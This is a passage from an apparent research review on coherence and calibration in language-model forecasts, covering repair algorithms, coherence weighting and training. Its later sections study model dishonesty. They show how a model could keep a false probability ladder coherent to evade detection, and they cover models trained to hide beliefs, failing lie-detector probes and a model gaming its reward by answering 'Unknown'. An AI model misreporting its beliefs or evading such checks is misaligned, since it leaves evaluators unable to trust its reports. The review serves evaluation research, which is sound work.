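*Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026) uses examples to show that several definitions of calibration for numerical quantities do not imply one another. On a ladder, for instance, a model's answers of 0.5 might be too low on the bottom rungs and too high on the top rungs, but correct when averaged over all rungs. The study should therefore report calibration separately for low, middle and high rungs, and also report how often outcomes fall below the model's 90% values.

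Calibration also shouldn't be the only measure of success, because judging forecasts only by coherence and calibration can rank a useless forecast above an informative one. The same paper on pitfalls gives the example of a papal election with 100 candidates. A forecaster who gives each candidate a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated and coherent, but provides no useful information. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster is less well calibrated, and the probabilities sum to only 0.975, but the average Brier score is better, at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

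The researchers should choose the check, the violation score and the control variables using one set of ladders, then test their predictions of calibration error on ladders from a later period. Otherwise, they could try many combinations and report the one that happened to fit best. They should compare their predictions with a baseline that uses only the stated probabilities and the difficulty of the questions. Violations are useful as a warning only if adding them to the baseline improves its predictions for the new ladders.

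An experiment could also show whether changes in coherence affect calibration. Andrews and Sarkar raised a model's arbitrage profit by up to ten times by adding irrelevant personal notes to the prompt. Researchers could add such notes to a random half of the ladders and compare the two halves' excess scores once the outcomes are known. The questions in both halves would be equally difficult on average, so difficulty could not explain any difference in calibration.

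## Repairing a ladder and training models to be coherent

Contradictions in a ladder are easy to remove by adjusting the answers afterwards until they fit together. A developer can also try to train the model to give coherent answers. The right adjustment lowers the total squared error of the answers whatever the outcome, but the guaranteed improvement is usually tiny. Training might achieve more, but it can also teach a model to give coherent answers without forecasting any better.

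### Repairing rungs in the wrong order

The standard repair for rungs in the wrong order is the *pool-adjacent-violators algorithm*, which replaces them with their average:

1. Start at the lowest threshold and move up one rung at a time.
2. If a rung has a higher probability than the one before it, give both their average and treat them as one block.
3. Compare this block with the rung or block before it. If the order is still wrong, merge the two and give every rung in the new block the average of all its original answers.
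4. Continue until the top rung.

In the solar ladder, the second answer, 0.60, is correctly below the first, 0.85. The third answer, 0.64, is higher than the second, so both become their average, 0.62. This is still below 0.85, and the last answer, 0.25, is below 0.62, so the repaired ladder is 0.85, 0.62, 0.62 and 0.25. Sometimes averaging two answers means a third must be included. With the answers 0.55, 0.50, 0.66 and 0.20, the middle two become 0.58, which is higher than 0.55, so the first three answers all become their average, 0.57.

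The algorithm finds the correctly ordered answers with the smallest total squared distance from the original ones. In the solar ladder, this lowers the total squared error of the two rungs in every case:

| Solar share | Error with 0.60 and 0.64 | Error with 0.62 and 0.62 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or below | 0.7696 | 0.7688 | 0.0008 |
| 20 to 30 | 0.5696 | 0.5288 | 0.0408 |
| Above 30 | 0.2896 | 0.2888 | 0.0008 |

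For two rungs reversed by g, the reduction is g²/2, plus another g if the quantity lands between them. The reduction is larger in that case because the original answers gave "above 30" a higher probability than "above 20", and only "above 20" came true.

Other repairs don't have this guarantee. Lowering 0.64 to 0.60 also puts the rungs in order, but it raises the error from 0.2896 to 0.32 if the share is above 30. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* repairs market prices by setting the negative probabilities of ranges to zero and rescaling the rest. On the solar ladder, this method would raise the total error of the four rungs from 0.875 to 0.894 if the share ended above 40.

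### Why some coherent forecast is always better

In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved that for any finite set of questions, not just ladders, every incoherent set of answers has a coherent replacement with a better total score in every possible outcome, and that coherent answers have no such replacement. The theorem covers the Brier score and every other continuous, strictly proper score that adds up question by question. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, Pruss (2021) notes that later work extended the theorem to scores that don't add up this way, and proves it under a weaker condition than continuity.

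For the Brier score, the proof can be pictured geometrically. Each possible outcome is a list of zeros and ones, with one entry per question, and the coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these lists. The total squared error is the squared distance from the forecast to the list for the actual outcome. An incoherent forecast lies outside the set of averages. The point in the set nearest to it, called the *projection*, is closer than the original forecast to every list, so it has a smaller error whatever happens.

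Projection reduces the total squared error by at least the squared distance between the original forecast and its projection. Squaring makes this guaranteed reduction small. In an example from Predd and colleagues, a forecaster assigns 0.95 to an event and 0.55 to a broader event that includes it. Moving both answers to 0.75 removes the 0.40 reversal but guarantees a reduction of only 0.08 in a total error that ranges from 0.205 to 1.205, depending on the outcome.

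The guarantee also applies only to the total error, so the repair can make an individual answer worse. If the solar share is 20 or below, raising "above 20" from 0.60 to 0.62 increases that answer's error from 0.36 to 0.3844. The total still falls because the error for "above 30" falls by slightly more.

### Including the ranges

Repairing only the rungs of the solar ladder creates a new contradiction. The repaired answers are both 0.62, which implies that the share has no chance of ending between 20 and 30, but the model gave that range a probability of 0.15. Rescaling the five parts to sum to 1 only lowers that probability to 0.13, which still contradicts the rungs.

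A full repair therefore has to adjust all eight answers together. It finds probabilities for the five parts that are not negative, sum to 1, and minimize the sum of the squared changes to the eight answers. This is a *quadratic program*, which standard software can solve.

| Question | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | 0.85 | 0.838 |
| Above 20 | 0.60 | 0.644 |
| Above 30 | 0.64 | 0.564 |
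| Above 40 | 0.25 | 0.257 |
| Up to 10 | 0.20 | 0.162 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.22 | 0.194 |
| 20 to 30 | 0.15 | 0.080 |
| 30 to 40 | 0.30 | 0.307 |

The range answers help locate the error. Without them, the algorithm moved "above 20" and "above 30" by the same amount. With them, "above 30" moves almost twice as far, because it also conflicts with the answers for "30 to 40" and "above 40". The repair lowers the total squared error by 0.015, or about 0.002 per answer, whatever the share turns out to be.

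With range questions, a repair can also remove part of a systematic bias. In the earlier example of a pull towards 50%, the model's underlying probability for "above 40" was 0.10, but its answer was 0.18. The rungs were in order, so a repair using only the rungs would change nothing. Adjusting all eight answers together lowers "above 40" to 0.12 and raises "above 10" from 0.82 to 0.86, closer to the underlying 0.90.

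### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues tested automatic repair with a system called ArbitrageForecaster. Given a question, it writes logically related questions, asks a base model the whole set, including the original, and adjusts the answers until they are coherent. It then returns the adjusted answer to the original question. It makes the same adjustment as the logarithmic arbitrage score, which for two rungs in the wrong order means averaging their log-odds. For the solar ladder's 0.60 and 0.64, both this method and pool-adjacent-violators give 0.62, but for answers of 0.01 and 0.05, averaging log-odds gives 0.023 and pool-adjacent-violators gives 0.03.

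The system's answers can still contradict each other, because it repairs a different set of questions each time. Suppose the base model gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to three wordings of one question. If the system compares the first wording with the second, it returns about 0.55. If someone then asks the second wording, the system may compare it with the third and return about 0.65. Repeating the process on its own output reduces the gap, but the number of questions grows quickly. With two questions per check, four rounds can need 16 answers from the base model.

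Paleka and colleagues applied up to four rounds of repair to answers from GPT-4o-mini. The answers became more coherent on the checks used for the repair, and additional rounds increased the improvement. It was largest for an event and its complement, smaller for two wordings of one question, and smallest for a rule about conditional probabilities. Repairing for complements and wording together made neither worse. But the researchers found no reliable improvement on other checks or in accuracy.

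This result is consistent with the theorem. The guaranteed gain is small and applies to the whole set of answers, but ArbitrageForecaster returns only one answer from each set. Repair is also limited to the information already in the model's answers. If two answers rest on the same wrong estimate, averaging them won't correct it.

### Weighting forecasters by their coherence

A more promising use of contradictions is deciding how much to trust each member of a group. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) asked people extra, logically related questions. They repaired each person's answers, then gave more weight to people whose answers needed less repair. This improved the pooled forecasts by up to 30% compared with a simple average.

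A common formula for the weight is

weight = e^(−βd),

where d is the distance between a person's original and repaired answers, and β sets how heavily to penalize incoherence. With β = 5, the solar ladder's distance of 0.12 would give the model 54% of the weight of a perfectly coherent forecaster. A model that answered 0.5 to all eight questions would get only 3%. If the ladder had no range questions, however, the model that always answers 0.5 would get full weight.

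This happened in one of two datasets that Collins, Mandel and colleagues analysed. Participants estimated how likely a turtle with a certain gene was to belong to a certain species. Weighting by coherence reduced the average error by up to 38.0% compared with a simple average. But four participants answered 0.50 to every question, which happened to be coherent. Larger groups sometimes did worse because they were more likely to include one of these four.

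In the other dataset, from the study by Karvetski and colleagues, people judged statements such as "Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon", and weighting reduced the average error by up to 21.4%. Both figures are the best results among hundreds of combinations of weighting formula and group size, so a typical gain would be smaller. Weighting worked better when related statements were far apart in the test. People who know the answer are coherent wherever the statements appear, but people who are guessing find it harder to stay coherent once they have forgotten their earlier answers. Asking a language model each question in a separate session may have the same advantage.

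These questions had known answers, though, and a person who knows a fact can give it a probability of 1. Nobody can be certain of the solar share in 2035, so coherence may be a weaker sign of knowledge in forecasting. The best evidence on real forecasts comes from *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, which used nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 people on the 2008 US presidential election. Weighting people by their likely credibility made the pooled forecasts significantly more accurate than repairing them without weights.

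Giving more weight to coherent forecasters has also failed to improve accuracy. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) asked 50 British intelligence analysts which of four fictional tribes a detainee belonged to. Each analyst's four probabilities should have summed to 1, but the average sum was about 1.65. Repairing the probabilities reduced the average error from 0.23 to 0.15, and then averaging them across all 50 analysts reduced it to 0.09. Giving more weight to coherent analysts did slightly worse than weighting everyone equally.

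The 35% improvement from repair is also weak evidence about the analysts' knowledge. When Mandel and colleagues applied the same repair to random numbers, the average error fell 36%, from 0.33 to 0.21. Much of the benefit came from shrinking totals that were far too high. Answering 0.25 for every tribe would have given an average error of 0.135, lower than the average analyst's error after repair. A large improvement may therefore only mean that the original answers were very incoherent.

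Coherence on one subject is also a poor predictor of accuracy on another. When Collins and colleagues set each weight using a person's coherence on other general-knowledge questions, most of the benefit disappeared. Fan, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, likewise found that weighting helped more on the questions used to set the weights than on unrelated ones. Someone pooling several models' forecasts of solar power should therefore weight them by their coherence on solar ladders, not by a general coherence score. All these studies tested people, so it is unclear how well the method would work for models.

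### Training on outcomes

Training a model to forecast better can also make it more coherent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on about 50,000 questions generated from news articles. For each question, the model gave a short answer, such as the name of Ukraine's next prime minister, and the probability q that it was correct. A right answer earned 1 + [1 − (1 − q)²] points and a wrong one lost q² points. The training also included 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, scored with the Brier score alone. The reward did not compare answers to different questions.

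Chandak and colleagues then tested the model on Paleka and colleagues' questions about events up to 2028. The main text reports that arbitrage scores improved by 44% and frequentist scores by 19%, but an appendix gives overall improvements of only 15% and 4%. The average arbitrage score for implications, the check closest to a ladder's order rule, improved, falling by about two thirds, but answers about events and their complements became less coherent.

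The dominance theorem gives one reason to expect some improvement, since incoherent answers always lose points under a proper score. But this incentive is weak. In the solar ladder, full coherence would improve the Brier score by only about 0.002 per answer, which chance variation in outcomes can easily hide. The gains may instead come from better forecasting overall, since the model also became more accurate and better calibrated. Or its answers may have become less extreme, which can lower the logarithmic arbitrage score even if the gaps stay the same size.

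Training on outcomes can also make a model coherent by making it overconfident. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training on outcomes can push predictions towards 0% or 100%. Certainty about one outcome is perfectly coherent, so the model's arbitrage profit would fall to zero as its overconfidence grew.

### Rewarding coherence directly

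*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* also suggests extra rewards for consistent reasoning and for answering questions related to the main one. A yes-or-no outcome is a poor training signal on its own because a model can often guess correctly for the wrong reasons. Adding related questions makes it less likely that a model is rewarded for a lucky guess.

Andrews describes a study by Kim and colleagues (2026) that trained models with a *self-consistency loss*, a penalty for disagreement among a model's own answers. The study concerned the *martingale property*, which requires a forecaster's current probability to equal the average of the probabilities it expects to hold after learning more. For example, suppose a model gives "above 20" a probability of 0.60 and expects next year's data to change this to either 0.80 or 0.50. It must then give a one-in-three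 chance to the rise to 0.80. The training reduced violations of this rule. An ordinary ladder doesn't test the rule, because all its questions use the same information.

Andrews proposes penalizing a model during training for arbitrage profit, which is the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. The developer would generate sets of related events, ask the model for their probabilities, and set the penalty in proportion to this profit. The developer would also describe each event in several ways and count contradictions between the resulting probabilities, to prevent the model from learning particular phrases. A second model could look for new questions on which the first is likely to contradict itself.

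For the solar ladder, the penalty would affect only the three answers in the most profitable bet, not the other five, until the contradiction between those three had shrunk. Raising "above 20" by 0.03 would reduce the profit by 0.01, as would lowering "20 to 30" or "above 30" by 0.03. The penalty applies equally to all three answers, even if only one is wrong, so it pushes the model towards coherence but not necessarily towards the truth.

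Andrews and Sarkar suggest that such a reward could train models to reason about related events before answering a single question. They point to GPT-OSS-120B, which was almost perfectly coherent when it was given all 14 events together. They also expect the reward to be less noisy than one from a learned reward model, because a linear program computes it exactly. Neither paper trains a model this way. Andrews stresses that the penalty should only supplement other training signals.

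### When the contradiction disappears but the error remains

A model trained with a penalty may find an easier way to avoid it than forecasting well. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded their model using only a version of the Brier score, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions, because those answers weren't penalized. Adding points for correct answers reduced the share to about 4%.

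A coherence penalty has similar loopholes. Range questions can detect a model that answers 50% to everything, but a model could still give every quantity the same distribution, such as 0.2 for each of the five parts. Its forecasts would be useless, yet its arbitrage profit would be zero on every ladder.

Silent repair has a similar effect without any training. Consider the model whose underlying probability for "above 40" is 0.10 but whose stated probability is 0.18. Suppose its developer uses it in a system that asks it only the exceedance questions and calculates the range probabilities by subtraction. All eight answers now fit together, but "above 40" is still 0.18, and the only visible sign of the bias is gone. Correlations between violations and Brier scores in unrepaired answers also may not hold for this system. A developer who repairs answers should therefore keep the originals and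 report their violations too.

Outside testers, who may not know about the repair or the training, can use *held-out checks*, which neither process used. These checks need new events, because no further rule can expose a contradiction in answers that are already coherent. For a model trained on the solar ladder, a tester could ask about:

- thresholds of 15 and 25, with the ranges between them
- combinations such as "below 10 or above 40"
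- conditional questions, such as the chance of exceeding 30 if the share exceeds 20
- the values that the share has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of not exceeding
- quantities from subjects that the training didn't cover

The tester should score the model's answers before and after the change and compare the scores with its accuracy on questions that have since resolved.

| What the change did | Violations on trained checks | Violations on held-out checks | Brier score |
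|---|---|---|---|
| Improved the forecasts | Fall | Fall | Improves |
| Taught or patched only the check | Fall | Stay about the same | Stays about the same |
| Made the model coherent but uninformative | Fall | Fall | Gets worse |

ArbitrageForecaster fits the second row. Chandak and colleagues trained their model with a reward that used none of the coherence checks, so all of the checks were held out. The model's accuracy improved and its average violations fell, which fits the first row, but its results on complements got worse, which does not.

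Held-out checks can't distinguish the first row from the third. A model that always gives the same coherent distribution will pass them no matter how many new thresholds the tester adds. Only resolved questions will show that its forecasts are worse. Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing checks at random during training or letting an adversary choose them. Both would make it harder for a model to learn individual checks, but neither would penalize forecasts that are coherent but wrong.

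## Using coherence on questions nobody can yet resolve

Coherence tests can find some of the errors in a forecast about 2035 long before anyone knows the outcome. They can also help an evaluator judge whether the model stated what it believed, which even the outcome would not settle, but they provide much less evidence about honesty than about error.

### Tests on distant questions

Paleka and colleagues designed 900 questions about events up to 2028 to test coherence when the answers aren't yet known. A language model wrote the questions from the standpoint of October 1, 2024. One asks whether Switzerland will hold a national referendum on joining the European Union. The researchers turned the questions into 300 sets for each of their ten rules and tested one forecaster, GPT-4o with written reasoning. It failed most often on two rules about conditional probabilities, with failure rates of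 66% and 65%.

They describe these scores as the best available proxy for comparing long-term forecasting ability, but with many caveats. One is that their evidence linking violations to accuracy comes from questions that resolved between May and August 2024. The link could be weaker for distant events, about which a model has less information. For example, a model might give the same low probability to every dramatic event before 2028, and these tied answers would never break the implication rule.

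The researchers published GPT-4o's answers to the 2028 set, so in early 2028 anyone can check whether the answers that broke a rule were also less accurate. Until then, a model that sees the questions in its training data can't memorize the outcomes, as it could with an ordinary benchmark, because there are none yet. A developer could still train a model to pass the checks, so Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping part of any future set secret.

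For true ladders, the long-range evidence comes from the stock-return questions that Andrews and Sarkar put to GPT-OSS-120B.

| Day of the return | Mean arbitrage profit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Next trading day | 0.0021 | 0.0015 to 0.0027 |
| In 2 years | 0.0080 | 0.0064 to 0.0099 |
| In 5 years | 0.0070 | 0.0056 to 0.0088 |
| In 10 years | 0.0077 | 0.0060 to 0.0096 |

Distance may not explain the higher profits, because the long-range prompts also contain extra explanations, and even small changes in wording can matter. For example, next-day answers were significantly more coherent when the introduction mentioned the next three days instead of the next two. To isolate the effect of distance, researchers would have to ask about the next day in the same long format.

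The test also provides little evidence about questions such as the solar share. It uses the stock's return on one day, not its total return over the decade, and a single day's return is nearly unpredictable no matter how far away that day is. But uncertainty about the solar share grows with each additional year of construction and policy changes.

A tester who wants evidence of accuracy has to look at questions that resolve sooner, such as the same solar ladder for 2027 and 2028. If the model is well calibrated on those, that is some evidence that its 2035 probabilities are accurate, though it could still misjudge how growth changes later.

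### The argument from coherence to honesty

A model might have a reasonable estimate of the solar share but state a different one, for example because its training rewarded answers that people like to hear. Coherence seems to offer a way of detecting this. People who invent a story often contradict themselves when questioned repeatedly, and a ladder questions the model repeatedly about one quantity. The argument needs three premises:

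1. The model has one probability distribution for the quantity.
2. If the model is honest, its answers report that distribution faithfully.
3. If the model is dishonest, it can't keep its false answers consistent across separate sessions.

If all three were true, honest ladders would be coherent and dishonest ones would not, so the test would separate them perfectly.

A model can be honest even about things it can't know, as Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. To be honest on a ladder, it only has to state the probability it assigns to each event, if it assigns one.

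That condition is the problem with the first premise. A model can give different probabilities for the same event depending on the answer format, as an earlier section showed, and also on the instructions. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models for the probability that a patient had a certain medical condition. Repeated answers to the same prompt had a standard deviation of about 0.10 on average. When the prompt also told the model to reason in a Bayesian way, its average answer typically moved by about 0.19. It isn't obvious which of the two averages should count as the model's belief.

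Models can also play characters whose beliefs differ from their usual answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) note in *Did you lie?* that a role-play prompt may lead a model to sincerely adopt a false belief, in which case its false statements would not be lies. If one rung's wording suggests a cautious engineer and another's suggests an enthusiastic investor, each answer could be honest for its role and still contradict the other.

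The second premise fails whenever an honest model's answers contain noise, depend on new reasoning in each session or lean towards 50%. But this problem is small for some current models. In Potash's test, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the values implied by their other answers by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. If honest models rarely contradict themselves, each contradiction is more suspicious.

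The third premise becomes less plausible for the same reason. A model that can keep its honest answers consistent across sessions can probably keep false ones consistent too.

### How a false ladder can be coherent

Suppose a model's actual probabilities for the solar share exceeding 10, 20, 30 and 40 are 0.85, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.25. The table compares these with two ladders of dishonest answers. In one, the model lowers the probability for every threshold and adjusts the probabilities for the ranges to match. In the other, it lowers only the probability for "above 20".

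| Question | Belief | Every rung lowered | Only "above 20" lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Above 20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Above 30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Above 40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Up to 10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 20 to 30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 30 to 40 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Arbitrage profit | 0 | 0 | 0.067 |

Lowering only "above 20" puts the rungs out of order, because "above 30" now has a higher probability. If the model lowered "above 20" to 0.50 instead, the rungs would stay in order, but the range answers would still give an arbitrage profit of 0.033. When the model lowers every rung and adjusts the ranges to match, seven of the eight answers are false and the profit is zero. The test therefore detects a lie about one rung but misses a lie kept consistent across the rungs and ranges.

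This works even if the sessions share no memory, as long as they all apply the same rule. For example, the model could work out its honest exceedance probability in each session and state the square of that probability, which would give 0.72, 0.36, 0.20 and 0.06. Any rule that never gives the higher of two probabilities the lower stated value keeps the rungs in order.

Range questions make this kind of lie harder. To answer "20 to 30", the model has to work out the probabilities for both rungs, square them and subtract one from the other. If it squared its probability for each of the five parts instead, the results would sum to 0.21 rather than 1. But the model could lie more easily by answering every question as if it were about a country where solar power grows more slowly. The false ladder would be as coherent as the model's honest ladder for that other country.

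A model could also produce such a ladder without any plan to mislead. Friedl and colleagues study an agent trained on feedback from an evaluator who can't observe everything the agent is asked about. The agent might learn to give its own best guess, or the answer the evaluator would consider correct. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, both strategies score perfectly in training. Friedl and colleagues prove that training can then produce either strategy, as long as it doesn't favor one capable agent over another and the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside the training. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent gives the evaluator's answers.

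Their result concerns training, but it also shows why passing a coherence test is weak evidence of honesty. Suppose the evaluator's expectations are coherent and predict slow growth in solar power. A model that reproduces them will give coherent probabilities across the ladder, but it will be dishonest if its own forecast is for faster growth.

*Truth and Deception* (2026), an economic theory paper, reaches a related conclusion about penalties. It models a sender who knows something and a receiver who learns about it only from the sender's report. A penalty for creating false beliefs can improve communication if someone eventually observes the truth. If nobody ever does, and the penalty depends only on the reports and the language used, the sender can mislead the receiver without changing anything that whoever enforces the penalty sees. In the model, the penalty then has no effect, and only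 the sender's own reluctance to lie limits deception. Solar questions do eventually resolve, so this extreme case does not fully apply to them.

### Experiments with models told to mislead

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which they told a model to misreport a threshold ladder and measured how coherent the ladder remained. A few similar experiments have had mixed results.

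The most favorable evidence for the honesty argument comes from mathematics. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write honest solutions to difficult problems and others that were deliberately "incorrect but convincing". They grouped about five problems on related topics and scored the solutions with a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The small model gave the false solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones when it scored each solution alone. But the honest solutions to related problems made each other easier to predict than the false ones did.

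Qiu and colleagues call their experiments preliminary, and they use "coherence" to mean this mutual predictability, not obedience to the rules of probability. Mathematics may also be an unusually favorable case, because correct solutions to related problems rely on the same theorems, while errors can differ from one solution to the next. False forecasts of solar power, however, could all come from one false distribution and so be consistent with each other.

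*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) studied dilemmas in which being honest means giving something up. In one, a manager praises an employee for a teammate's analysis, and the employee would lose a raise by correcting the mistake. When a model recommended deception, rewording the dilemma or sampling a new answer often changed its recommendation. Recommendations to be honest were much more stable.

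Part of this difference could come from how common each answer was. The models favored honesty in about 80% of cases when they answered without reasoning first. If every answer were an independent draw with an 80% chance of being honest, 80% of the deceptive answers would change on a second draw, compared with 20% of the honest ones. Recommending that someone else deceive a manager also differs from misreporting a probability. But if false probabilities were equally unstable, a ladder would detect many of them.

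*Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether models can keep up a lie. The researchers told several models from 2024 to deceive consistently, asked them trivia, translation and arithmetic questions, and returned to each question after an unrelated task. When GPT-4o gave a second false answer, that answer was consistent with the first in up to 88% of cases, and the figure for OpenAI's o1 was 75%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave a second false answer only 7% to 8% of the time.

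These results show that two years ago some models could maintain a false story, at least within one conversation, where they could still see their first answer. Asking each question in a ladder in a separate session would hide the earlier answers. But a model could still keep a false distribution consistent by applying the same rule in every session, without needing to remember its earlier answers as it would with invented trivia.

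Other researchers have used inconsistency as a sign of deception. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, gave 16 models puzzles about who can contact whom, based on a list of known contacts. Their score counts cases where a model fails a long puzzle but correctly answers a shorter question about part of it. They treat the answer to the shorter question as the model's belief and the answer to the long puzzle as its statement.

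Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this score alone can't distinguish deception from a lack of ability, so they add a second score that measures whether errors favor one kind of conclusion. They regard high values on both as strong evidence of deception. But a model that tends to assume missing links in long puzzles would also score high on both. Ladders have the same ambiguity, because a consistent bias can be an honest mistake.

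Researchers could run the missing experiment with fairly little compute. They would ask a model about the same few hundred ladders under three conditions: with no special instruction, with an instruction to understate the quantity, and with an instruction that also explains how to understate it consistently. They would ask each question in a separate session. Comparing the violations across conditions would show how often the test detects misreporting and how often it raises a false alarm.

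### How many flagged ladders would be dishonest

Both rates matter, because misreporting may be rare. Suppose a model misreports 5% of its ladders, and the test flags 60% of those and 25% of the honest ones. These rates are made up for illustration. Out of 2,000 ladders, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Honest | 475 | 1,425 | 1,900 |
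| Total | 535 | 1,465 | 2,000 |

Of the 535 flagged ladders, 60 (11%) are misreported. A ladder that passes has a 2.7% chance of being misreported, down from 5% before the test. The test provides some information, but an evaluator who accused the model of dishonesty after every flag would be wrong about eight times out of nine.

For half the flags to be right while the test still catches 60% of dishonest ladders, it could flag only about 3% of honest ones. With current models, the test may flag far more honest ladders than that, since the models in *From Prompts to Posteriors* usually broke the rules in more than half of the question sets without any instruction to mislead. If the test also flagged 60% of honest ladders, a flag would provide no information about honesty.

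If the model misreports skillfully, computing every answer from one false distribution, the test might flag only 10% of its misreported ladders, compared with 25% of honest ones. A ladder that passes would then have a 5.9% chance of being misreported, slightly higher than before the test.

Comparing topics is more promising than judging single ladders. An evaluator who suspects that a model favors its developer could write 20 ladders about the developer's products and 20 similar ones about a competitor's. At the rates in the table, the test would flag about 12 of the first 20 if the model misreported all of them, and about five of the other 20. Such a difference would be worth investigating, though it could have an innocent cause, such as more conflicting news about one of the companies.

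### Comparing stated probabilities with choices

Another test is whether a model acts on the probabilities it states. Yamin and colleagues ran this test on DeepSeek R1, Llama-4 Scout and two versions of GPT-5, using four medical tasks. In one session, the model gave the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, it saw the same evidence and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

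Their main test checks whether the model's choices depend on information that doesn't affect its stated probabilities. Suppose a model gives two patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and only one of them has it. If the stated probability is all the model believes about the disease, it should be equally likely to diagnose either patient. If it diagnoses the sick patient more often across many such pairs, its choices depend on information missing from its stated probabilities.

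They found signs of such information in all 16 combinations of model and task. Knowing whether the patient was actually ill improved predictions of the model's choice by up to 23%, although the improvement was often small. In 12 combinations, a significant improvement remained after the researchers also accounted for the evidence the model had seen.

Failing the test doesn't prove that the models were hiding anything, because a noisy but honest model could fail it too. A random error in the probability it states in one session would not affect its choice in the other. Repeated probabilities in this study varied by about 0.10, so noise may explain part of the result.

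The main test also requires knowing who was ill, so it doesn't work for a question about 2035. A second test needs no outcomes. When a model states a higher probability of disease, it should choose "yes" over "no" at least as often as it does when it states a lower one. The models almost always passed, except Llama on diabetes, which failed in half of the comparisons. Choices that involved deferring produced more failures, but GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had none on any task.

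An evaluator could compare a probability the model states on a ladder with its choices between two bets. One bet pays if the solar share exceeds 20%, and the other pays if someone draws a red ball from a box of 100. Suppose the model states 0.40 for "above 20" but, in separate sessions, chooses the solar bet until the box contains 60 red balls. Those choices fit a probability of 0.60, which contradicts the stated 0.40. This can happen even if all the stated probabilities are coherent.

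The comparison assumes that the model tries to win the bets. Yamin and colleagues avoid assuming any particular goal because such an assumption is hard to justify for a language model, which receives nothing if it wins. A model could also use the same false distribution for both its statements and its choices. Yamin and colleagues say their tests can show that stated probabilities are not a rational agent's beliefs, but can't prove that they are.

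Choices and coherence provide different information. Models that did better on the choice tests did not reliably give more coherent probabilities. An evaluator who uses both can detect some misreporting that either alone would miss.

### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, can look for beliefs there. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used a coherence rule to do this. Their *probe*, a simple function that turns activations into a probability, gives p⁺ to a statement and p⁻ to its negation. Training minimizes the average of

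(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities sum to 1. The second term prevents the probe from always answering 0.5. The method doesn't need labels for which statements are true.

Satisfying this rule doesn't show that a probe tracks truth, just as a ladder can be coherent but false. Many other properties also switch between a statement and its negation. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can satisfy the rule perfectly while tracking an arbitrary property. In their experiments, the method sometimes detected an irrelevant word they had added to the text, or the opinion of a character mentioned in it. A probe that tracks a character's opinion can give perfectly coherent probabilities that are not the model's beliefs.

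More recent probes usually learn from examples of honest and dishonest answers instead. Cooney and colleagues tested two such probes, a classifier that uses the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no", and another language model that reads the written reasoning. When models were prompted to lie about facts they could otherwise state correctly, the methods worked fairly well, and better on more capable models.

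The two probes and the classifier worked much less well on 13 models that the researchers had trained to hide something. One of these models, which believed that the user was a woman, used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The median accuracy of the probes and classifier fell from between 0.81 and 0.85 to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. Reading the models' written reasoning had an accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

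That selection was hard to avoid. To test a lie detector, researchers need to know that a model believes the opposite of what it says, and finding that out is itself a form of lie detection. So they can test detectors only on lies that some method already exposes. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

Role-play also causes problems for lie-detection probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes it tested failed to identify the false statements reliably, especially when true and false answers came from the same character.

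A ladder about 2035 would be an even harder test. Most of these probes are trained on statements known to be true or false, and "the solar share will be above 20%" can't yet be called either. A model that believes it with probability 0.60 but states 0.40 hasn't asserted a falsehood that such a probe could detect. The probe would have to measure belief strength accurately enough to distinguish 0.60 from 0.40, and none of these studies tests that.

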